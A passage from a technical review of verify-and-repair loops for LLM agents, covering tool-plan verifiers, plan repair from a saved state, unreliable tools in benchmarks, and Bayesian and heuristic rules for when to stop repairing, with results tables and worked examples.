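If `depot_schedule` needs a depot and an area, and `track_parcel` returns a depot but no area, the compatibility is 1/2. The network also receives counts of how often one tool followed another in the training plans.

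To get examples of bad plans, Hao and colleagues damaged good ones by swapping a tool for a similar one, deleting steps, or merging several steps into one. The network learned to score each plan as exp(−c/τ), where c measures the damage and τ is a constant. An undamaged plan should score 1, and a badly damaged one close to 0. The network also learned to estimate the risk that each step uses the wrong tool and the risk that each link skips a step.

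If a new plan scores below a threshold, the system gives the frozen model a list of the risky places in the plan and a short list of candidate tools. The model may replace a tool, insert a step or leave the plan unchanged. The network scores the edited plan, and the system keeps the edits only if the score has risen.

The table gives the percentage of plans that exactly matched the reference plan when GPT-4o wrote each plan in one go. Every method used one round of corrections.

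| Correction | HuggingFace | Multimedia | DailyLife | UltraTool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 49.6 | 72.8 | 36.8 |
| Model revises its own plan | 31.2 | 48.4 | 48.2 | 30.8 |
| Model as verifier | 34.0 | 50.7 | 46.8 | 26.5 |
| Rule check of links | 34.8 | 51.6 | 72.8 | 42.4 |
| GNNVerifier | 43.8 | 58.6 | 78.8 | 42.8 |

Self-revision lowered the score on all four sets, and on DailyLife it spoiled about a quarter of all plans. The rule check did no harm and nearly matched GNNVerifier on UltraTool, where the two differed by about two plans out of 500. The rule check only tests whether two tools can connect, so it can't detect a wrong tool that happens to fit.

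Keeping only the edits that raise the score doesn't protect good plans unless the score is reliable. Hao and colleagues replaced the graph network with a plain one that doesn't pass information along the links. With their strongest planner, the share of correct HuggingFace plans fell to 33.0%, below the 41.2% achieved with no verifier. Edits that raised the plain network's score must often have made the plans worse.

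These results have two weaknesses. Hao and colleagues compared each plan with a reference plan instead of running it, so a different plan that would have worked counted as wrong. The network was also trained on about 2,700 plans from each dataset, while the prompted verifiers were not, so some of the network's advantage may come from having learned which tool sequences are common in that dataset. A developer whose tools change every month would have to keep collecting plans and retraining the network.

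### Planning and checking around a trained predictor

A company that predicts delivery dates would probably use a trained forecaster to make the predictions and a frozen model only to plan and check. *A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025) tests a similar arrangement for questions about images. In its system, VLAgent, a language model writes a short script that calls separate vision models. A parser checks the script before it runs, and two verifiers check the output afterwards.

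Removing the parser and both verifiers lowered scores by about 1% to 7%, depending on the benchmark and on which of four language models wrote the script. On GQA, a set of questions about photographs, accuracy rose when the parser and first verifier were added, and rose again with the second verifier. These gains are modest, and the experiment doesn't measure what the planner adds, because every version had one. Measuring that would require a comparison with a fixed script written once by a programmer. For the parcel system, whose plan is nearly the same for every customer, such a script might do just as well.

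### Keeping the part of a plan that works

VERIMAP restarts from the first step whenever it makes a new plan, even if the old plan failed only at the end. *REPOT* (Mazaheri, 2026) tests a way to keep the steps that worked. A model writes a program that prints a list of moves for a puzzle, such as Blocksworld or the Tower of Hanoi. Code plays the moves in an exact simulator until it reaches an illegal one. If the puzzle isn't solved, one further call shows the model the current state, the last four valid moves played, the moves that are now legal and the error, and the model continues from there.

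The control condition also allowed one more call, but for a fresh attempt. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved, out of 775 for the first four rows and 120 for the last two.

| Model | One attempt | Fresh second attempt | REPOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, with reasoning | 86.3 | 96.6 | 96.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, with reasoning | 81.3 | 84.1 | 87.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.1 | 87.5 | 86.1 |
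| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 58.7 | 68.0 | 61.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 49.2 | 54.2 | 69.2 |
| Nemotron-3 Nano 30B | 25.8 | 34.2 | 10.8 |

REPOT clearly beat a fresh attempt with Gemini and Gemma, and clearly lost to one with Nemotron and with GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning. The other two differences could be due to chance, as could those for two more open models. Comparing REPOT only with a single attempt would have hidden these mixed results, because it beat a single attempt with every model in the table except Nemotron.

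Mazaheri gives a condition for when REPOT should win:

q(r − b) > (1 − p − q)(b − b′)

Here p is the chance that the first plan works, and q is the chance that it fails but leaves a usable beginning. A repair from such a beginning works with probability r. A fresh attempt works with probability b after any failure, and b′ after a failure with no usable beginning. Because b is an average over both kinds of failure, the condition simplifies to requiring that repair succeed more often than a fresh attempt would on problems where the first plan fails but leaves a usable beginning.

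The condition assumes that REPOT does as well as a fresh attempt when no part of the plan can be kept, which doesn't seem to hold for weaker models. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning failed at first under both methods on 226 puzzles. Repair then solved none of them, while a fresh attempt solved 8.4%. Mazaheri has begun testing a version that makes a fresh attempt if less than 15% of the plan was good.

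Gemini's result may also overstate REPOT's advantage over a fresh attempt, because Mazaheri turned off random word choice and a fresh attempt therefore tends to repeat the first one. On the 112 puzzles where Gemini's first plan failed under both methods, a fresh attempt solved 3.6%, compared with 17.9% for repair. A fairer control would add some randomness to the second attempt.

In a separate test, Mazaheri inserted one wrong move into each of 550 correct partial solutions and had two models continue from there. The table gives the percentage they recovered.

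| What the model receives | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| The error message only | 20.7 | 3.1 |
| The current state | 83.1 | 40.4 |
| REPOT's full repair prompt | 80.7 | 59.6 |
| The same information, but starting again | 82.4 | 94.5 |

The useful lesson for developers is to include the current state in the repair prompt, because an error message is often hard to interpret without it. Keeping the good moves mattered less, and for GPT-5.4-mini it worked much worse than starting again. The paper's claim that every method with access to the saved state did well is too strong, because one that rolled back to an earlier state rescued only 13.1% and 4.5%.

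Splitting a plan into reusable parts is another way to avoid redoing good work. Using SOTERIA, the system that proves that plans obey company rules, He and colleagues compared a planner that wrote each plan whole with one that could insert ready-made, already proved sub-plans. Within eight retries, the whole-plan planner produced a fully proved plan in 38 of 60 cases, and the planner with sub-plans did so in 65 of 68. Whole plans tended to break a rule in a way that required a redesign, and retries didn't fix them. With sub-plans, most of the remaining failures were syntax errors, which a retry can fix. But having more proved plans raised the share of completed tasks only slightly, as the earlier SOTERIA results showed.

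### When a tool fails without an error message

All these loops depend on detecting when a step has gone wrong. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the tools are unreliable. The benchmark has 1,665 tools and 327 shopping tasks, such as finding the status of a refund. An agent has to search for the tools it needs, and each task takes at least five tool calls.

The basic setting includes unreliable tools, but their descriptions disclose the problem. In the harder settings, the benchmark also replaces some of the useful tools with faulty ones. Some of these return an error, and others have descriptions showing that they do a different job from the one the agent needs. The rest return a wrong value without an error, such as a refund status of "tuna". At least one working route to the answer always remains.

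GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks in the basic setting, around 30% when only one route remained, and 11.4% when that route was the longest. The fall to 11.4% reflects both faulty tools and a long route, so silent failures alone don't explain it. But when Liu and colleagues held the blocked tools fixed and changed only the type of fault, silent failures lowered accuracy the most for every model they compared.

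The agents' next calls may explain this. They never used an explicit error message as an input to another tool, but after a silent failure they passed the wrong value on in 42.2% of cases (55.9% for GPT-5.4). The task could then fail even if every later step ran without an error.

Giving the agents more chances barely helped. Whenever an agent was about to finish with a wrong answer, the test program prompted it to keep exploring, up to five times. This is equivalent to a perfect verifier that gives no reasons, yet most models gained less than five points. Even in the basic setting, in 78.0% of the unproductive calls in failed runs, the agent had already found a tool that would have moved the task forward. GPT-5.4 usually ended its failed runs by giving up, although its prompt stated that every task had a solution. Giving up does less harm than answering with a wrong value, as DeepSeek-V4-Flash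 did in 58.8% of its failures.

Liu and colleagues didn't test a pipeline with a verifier after each tool call, which would be a natural next experiment. Checking the value against a list of allowed refund statuses would catch "tuna" with almost no compute, and a frozen model asked whether the value makes sense would probably catch it too. But Zhu and colleagues' system, which compares each result with the planner's prediction, would rarely run such a check in PlanBench-XL, because it skips actions that only look something up and nearly every tool call there is a lookup.

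Real silent failures can be much harder to detect, because the wrong value is often plausible. If `depot_schedule` returned last month's timetable under this week's dates, it might list a van on Tuesday morning. The date would have the right format, the van would serve the right area, and the prediction of 8 December would agree with every tool result. The system would need a second source, such as the driver's rota, to find the error.

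## When should the loop stop before it reaches its cap?

A loop should stop when another repair would, on average, break more valid outputs than it would fix invalid ones. That point depends on the repairer, the task and the particular output, so no fixed number of rounds finds it reliably. A system can estimate it from the verifier's votes and a few hundred labelled examples. In the most detailed tests so far, though, using that estimate to decide when to stop worked little better than repairing every output or repairing none, whichever of the two was better for the case at hand.

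### Why a fixed number of rounds works badly

Wu and colleagues tested five rounds of repair on school arithmetic with the small model Qwen2.5-3B. The system repaired every output, including those the verifier had accepted. Validity rose from 74.0% to 87.5% in the favourable test, but fell from 70.0% to 11.6% in the "stress setting", which used corrupted problems. On single-turn tool calls from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), the same procedure cut validity from 81.2% to 37.2%.

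An intermediate number of rounds can also work best. In another test, the team cut off first drafts at 256 tokens, then gave the repairer corrupted problems from the third round on. Validity rose from 45% to 87% after two rounds and fell to 12% after six. The team designed the experiment to produce this peak, so it isn't a reason to prefer two rounds in general.

Under milder conditions, later rounds mostly waste money. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) sent seven models the error messages from their failed programs, and the first two of four repair attempts produced 76% to 95% of the total gain. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy mostly stayed flat after the first of five rounds of self-correction.

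The useful number of rounds also varies between models on the same task. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which models check whether the web addresses they cite exist. GPT-5.1 finished 87.3% of questions in two or three rounds. With the weaker GPT-5-nano, 48 invented addresses remained after up to 14 rounds, because the model kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

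*Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) weighs the improvement from each round against the resources it uses. If each round improves the output less than the one before but uses about the same resources, the best policy applies the same stopping threshold in every round. In the paper's experiments, this policy beat running a fixed number of rounds. But refinement improved the outputs of all three models tested, so the result doesn't cover a model whose repairs make the output worse.

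### How VRR-Stop decides

VRR-Stop, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, is for loops in which both the verifier and the repairer make mistakes. It keeps a running estimate, called the belief, of the probability that the current output is valid. Each round has four steps:

1. The verifier judges the output M times, and code counts the acceptances, S. The experiments used eight votes.
2. Code updates the belief, b, from the count.
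3. Code estimates the gain from one more repair, (1 − b)α − bβ, where α is the repair rate and β the damage rate.
4. If the gain is positive, the system repairs the output and starts another round. Otherwise it commits to the output, which means returning it as final.

The update in step 2 is Bayes' rule. With b⁻ as the belief before the vote,

b = b⁻(1 − ρ1)^S ρ1^(M − S) / [b⁻(1 − ρ1)^S ρ1^(M − S) + (1 − b⁻)ρ0^S (1 − ρ0)^(M − S)]

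The first belief is the usual share of valid first outputs. In the stress setting, that was 70%, the verifier's error rates were ρ0 = 0.364 and ρ1 = 0.177, and the repairer's rates were α = 0.320 and β = 0.786. Take the arithmetic answer of 75 dollars from the earlier example, which was right but won only four of eight votes:

- If valid: 0.7 × 0.823⁴ × 0.177⁴ = 0.000315
- If invalid: 0.3 × 0.364⁴ × 0.636⁴ = 0.000862
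- Belief: 0.000315 / (0.000315 + 0.000862) = 0.27

The expected gain is 0.73 × 0.320 − 0.27 × 0.786, or about 2 percentage points, so the system repairs the answer. One vote more would have changed the decision:

| Acceptances out of 8 | Belief | Expected gain from a repair | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | +27 points | Repair |
| 4 | 27% | +2 points | Repair |
| 5 | 75% | −51 points | Commit |

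After the repair, the starting belief for the next vote is b(1 − β) + (1 − b)α, or 29%. The repaired answer, 40 dollars, was wrong but won six votes. Those votes raise the belief to 81%, and the system commits to the answer. VRR-Stop would therefore have replaced a right answer with a wrong one here, even with the correct error rates.

The update also treats the eight votes as independent. Repeated votes from one model rarely are, so a belief of 81% is probably too confident.

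### What the experiments showed

The team estimated α and β using up to 300 labelled pairs of outputs from before and after a repair. They estimated the verifier's error rates without labels, by having it vote repeatedly on many outputs and fitting two groups to the vote counts. They assumed that the group with more acceptances was the valid one. The system never used a task's own label to decide when to stop on that task.

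The table gives the repairer's two rates and the percentage of final outputs that were valid. The first five rows cover school arithmetic, and MATH-500 covers competition mathematics. The last column is for VRR-Guard, a fallback for weak verifiers.

| Setting | α | β | No repair | Five forced repairs | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, favourable | 0.42 | 0.02 | 74.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
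| Qwen 3B, stress | 0.32 | 0.79 | 70.0 | 11.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Qwen 7B, stress | 0.00 | 0.91 | 87.5 | 7.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Mistral 7B, stress | 0.01 | 0.86 | 50.7 | 4.7 | 46.3 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, stress | 0.05 | 0.94 | 80.3 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 79.3 |
| MATH-500 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 79.8 | 15.0 | 79.8 | 79.6 |
| BFCL, single-turn | 0.15 | 0.62 | 81.2 | 37.2 | 78.2 | 81.0 |

The damage rates in the stress rows are extreme because the repairer worked from deliberately corrupted problems. The models also had only three to eight billion parameters. Newer models lose much less accuracy from an unnecessary revision. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, a second pass lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy on one benchmark from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2's from 84.2% to 83.1%.

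In the 3B stress setting, an ordinary loop that stopped when more than half the votes were acceptances reached 69.0%, and VRR-Stop scored 3.2 points higher. VRR-Stop's lead over no repair was 2.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to +4.8, so it could be chance. The paper's headline result is a lead of 60.6 points over five forced repairs, but few developers would keep repairing outputs that the verifier accepts.

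VRR-Stop also scored 2.8 points higher than a version that used the true error rates, which looks like luck. Its estimate of the false acceptance rate was 0.19 too low. With the other rates unchanged, that error raises the belief after four votes out of eight from 27% to 71%, so the system commits. The error would have made the system more cautious in a setting where caution helped.

Apart from that unclear 2.2-point lead, one of the two simple policies matched or beat VRR-Stop in every row. The break-even rule, which compares the starting validity with the fixed point α / (α + β), identifies the better simple policy in all seven rows. In the favourable setting, the starting validity of 74% is below the fixed point of 95%, so repair should help. In the others, the starting validity is far above the fixed point. A developer who has labelled the pairs can make this comparison without estimating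 a belief for each output.

### When the votes carry almost no information

VRR-Stop failed with Llama 3 8B, where validity fell from 80.3% to 22.3%. This verifier accepted 36% of invalid outputs and 39% of valid ones, for a discrimination J of 0.03. With rates this close, the vote counts couldn't be used to separate valid outputs from invalid ones. The method estimated the false rejection rate as 0.077, but the true rate was 0.609. More data didn't help, since the estimate from 120 examples had been closer, at 0.27.

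A valid output from this model typically won three of eight votes. With the true error rates, three votes leave the belief that the output is valid at 80%, where it started. With the wrong estimate, each rejection counts as strong evidence of an error, and the belief falls to about 0.2%. The system then repairs the output, and the repairer spoils 94% of the valid outputs it receives. The paper's discussion says that the estimation error inflated the belief, which would have stopped the loop, but by the paper's own formula the error lowered it.

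The safest remedy is to estimate the verifier's error rates from labelled outputs. The developer already needs labelled pairs of outputs for α and β, and can count how often the verifier accepts the outputs in those pairs. With the true error rates, the same stopping rule kept validity at 80.3%.

Changing how many votes it takes to reject an answer is not enough to make the loop stop at the right time. Samanta and colleagues took nine votes on each answer and tried correcting it after any rejection, after a majority of rejections, or only after all nine votes rejected it. Requiring more rejections protected more right answers but missed more wrong ones. Under all three rules, the share of right answers that the models made wrong was larger than the share of wrong answers that they fixed.

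### Keeping the best output so far

VRR-Guard keeps the first output as the current best and replaces it only if a later one beats it by at least five votes out of eight, so it doesn't estimate any error rates. At the end, it returns the best output instead of the latest. An output with four or more votes can't be replaced, because a later one would need at least nine. VRR-Guard would have kept the 75-dollar answer.

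With the Llama verifier, VRR-Guard reached 79.3%. Without its margin, keeping whichever output had the most votes reached only about 34%, because the verifier's random preferences kept replacing good outputs. In the other settings, the effect of the margin ranged from a 4-point loss to an 8-point gain. Wu and colleagues chose the margin of five by testing values on these same seven settings, so it may work less well elsewhere.

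VRR-Guard's protection has two drawbacks. In the favourable setting, VRR-Guard scored 6.5 points below five forced repairs. It also has to produce and judge the later outputs before it can reject them, which takes 48 verifier calls with five repairs. A developer who knows that J is close to zero would do better to return the first output, which takes no extra computation and scored 80.3% with Llama.

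A system can also undo a repair as soon as it looks harmful. *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) gives each answer an error score based on five sampled solutions, the model's stated confidence and a check of its reasoning. If the score rises by more than 0.1 after a repair, the system goes back to the previous answer. If the answers alternate between two versions, it returns the one with the lower score. It also stops when the score barely changes, or after three repairs.

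Removing the rollback lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 77.1%, a difference of about 12 of 440 tasks. Accuracy with caps of one to four repairs was 73.4%, 78.2%, 79.8% and 79.6%. The rollback can protect a good answer only if the error score reflects the damage, so it depends on the verifier as much as VRR-Guard does.

If a model chooses between the saved outputs, their order affects which one it picks. Reitich had Qwen 2.5 choose among four answers to each of 200 arithmetic questions. It picked the original answer 79.0% of the time when that answer came first and 28.0% after shuffling. With shuffling, it fixed more wrong answers but also abandoned more right ones. Listing the first output first therefore makes the model more likely to keep it, which is reasonable when most first outputs are valid.

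### Checking again or thinking longer

Before adding a second call, a developer should check whether the first one had a large enough token budget. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compares three ways of responding to a first answer from the frozen model Qwen3-4B: accepting it, asking the model to continue and revise it, or asking for active verification. In active verification, the model runs at least two checks suited to the answer, such as substituting it into the equation, and changes the answer only if a check fails.

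The SEVRA controller decides whether to accept an attempt or verify it. It uses signs that don't require an answer key, such as the attempt's length and whether it hit its 4,096-token limit. The table compares SEVRA with fixed policies and with a first attempt of up to 8,192 tokens. The last column shows the share of all questions on which a right answer became wrong.

| Test and policy | Right | Tokens per question | Spoiled |
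|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: accept | 59.0% | 4,313 | 0% |
| MATH-500: always continue | 72.0% | 8,007 | 3.6% |
| MATH-500: always verify | 75.5% | 8,125 | 2.2% |
| MATH-500: SEVRA | 76.3% | 7,104 | 1.0% |
| MATH-500: longer first attempt | 76.0% | 5,124 | 0% |
| GSM8K: accept | 93.4% | 1,180 | 0% |
| GSM8K: always verify | 93.4% | 2,932 | 1.3% |
| GSM8K: SEVRA | 94.5% | 1,335 | 0% |
| GSM8K: longer first attempt | 94.5% | 1,157 | 0% |

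SEVRA was the best way to use a second call, but the longer first attempt did about as well with fewer tokens. On GSM8K, raising the limit reduced token use because fewer answers needed a separate call to extract them.

Verification helped mostly when the first attempt was unfinished. On MATH-500, 45.4% of first attempts hit the limit, and only 11.9% of those were correct. Verification raised accuracy on these attempts to 48.7%, but lowered it from 98.2% to 97.8% on attempts that finished. A simple statistical model using a few signs, such as whether an attempt finished, scored 75.9%, close to the 76.3% scored by a trained language model with 1.7 billion parameters.

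Even with a limit of 8,192 tokens, 22.8% of the MATH-500 attempts ran out of tokens. The main comparison doesn't include the natural combination of giving the model a longer first attempt and verifying only the answers that still hit the limit.

The benefit of verification also depends on the type of question. On CommonsenseQA, whose answers are short, verifying every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3% and more than doubled the number of tokens used. Taking the most common of five answers raised accuracy to 78.4% but took about five times as much compute as generating one answer.

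### How to choose a cap

A developer can choose a cap with one labelled experiment:

1. Give the first attempt enough room, and add the format checks.
2. Collect a few hundred tasks like the ones the system will handle. Run more rounds than seem necessary, repair every output, and save the outputs, votes and token counts.
3. Label every output valid or invalid by the same rule. Mark separately the cases where only the format changed, which Chen and colleagues showed can pass for corrected reasoning.
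4. For each round, count the invalid outputs that became valid and the valid ones that became invalid. Count the verifier's false acceptances and false rejections too.
5. Spend the same number of tokens on fresh attempts at the same rejected tasks.
6. Choose the smallest cap beyond which another round isn't clearly worth its price, and test it on new tasks.
7. Keep the first output as a candidate, and replace it only on clear evidence.

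Repairing every output in step 2 lets the developer replay different stopping rules on the saved outputs without calling the model again. Suppose 240 of 300 first delivery predictions are valid, and replaying a loop that repairs only rejected outputs gives these invented results:

| Round | Fixed | Damaged | Net gain from repair | Net gain from fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 3 | +15 | +11 |
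| 2 | 6 | 3 | +3 | +4 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | −2 | +1 |

The first repair raises validity from 80% to 85%. The second adds one more point, but it fixes six outputs and damages three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A cap of one repair is sensible unless a wrong date would have very serious consequences.

A few hundred labels can still leave a wide margin of error. Here the repair rate depends on only 60 invalid outputs, so a measured rate of 30% has a 95% interval from 20% to 43%. Fewer labels are enough when repair helps or hurts a lot. Wu and colleagues found that estimation errors reversed 1.6% of stopping decisions with 50 calibration examples and 0.2% with 300.

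Repair can solve more or fewer tasks than fresh attempts. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave small programming models up to eight retries. At 1.5 billion parameters, fresh attempts solved 74.9% of tasks, while repair with test results solved 68.8% and used twice as many output tokens. Models that saw their failed program often wrote nearly the same one again. At seven billion parameters, the two methods were about equal. In Arimbur's tests, the larger Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% with repair and 90.9% with fresh attempts, which used twice as many tokens. That gap is only four problems, and the two methods also differed in how the model chose words, but it suggests that stronger models make better use of error messages.

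Verma recommends stopping after about two retries, although only 46% to 53% of the gain had come by that point. A higher cap may be worth the money if attempts are cheap and the tests are reliable.

The experiment may also show that the right cap is zero. Reitich measured the two rates on two sets of arithmetic problems, then used the rates to decide whether Llama 3.2 should see Mistral's worked solutions on a third set. The rates predicted that the solutions would do harm at every level of difficulty. Leaving them out kept average accuracy at 84.9%, compared with 64.9% when Llama always saw them. A developer who changes the model, the prompt or the task needs to measure the rates again.
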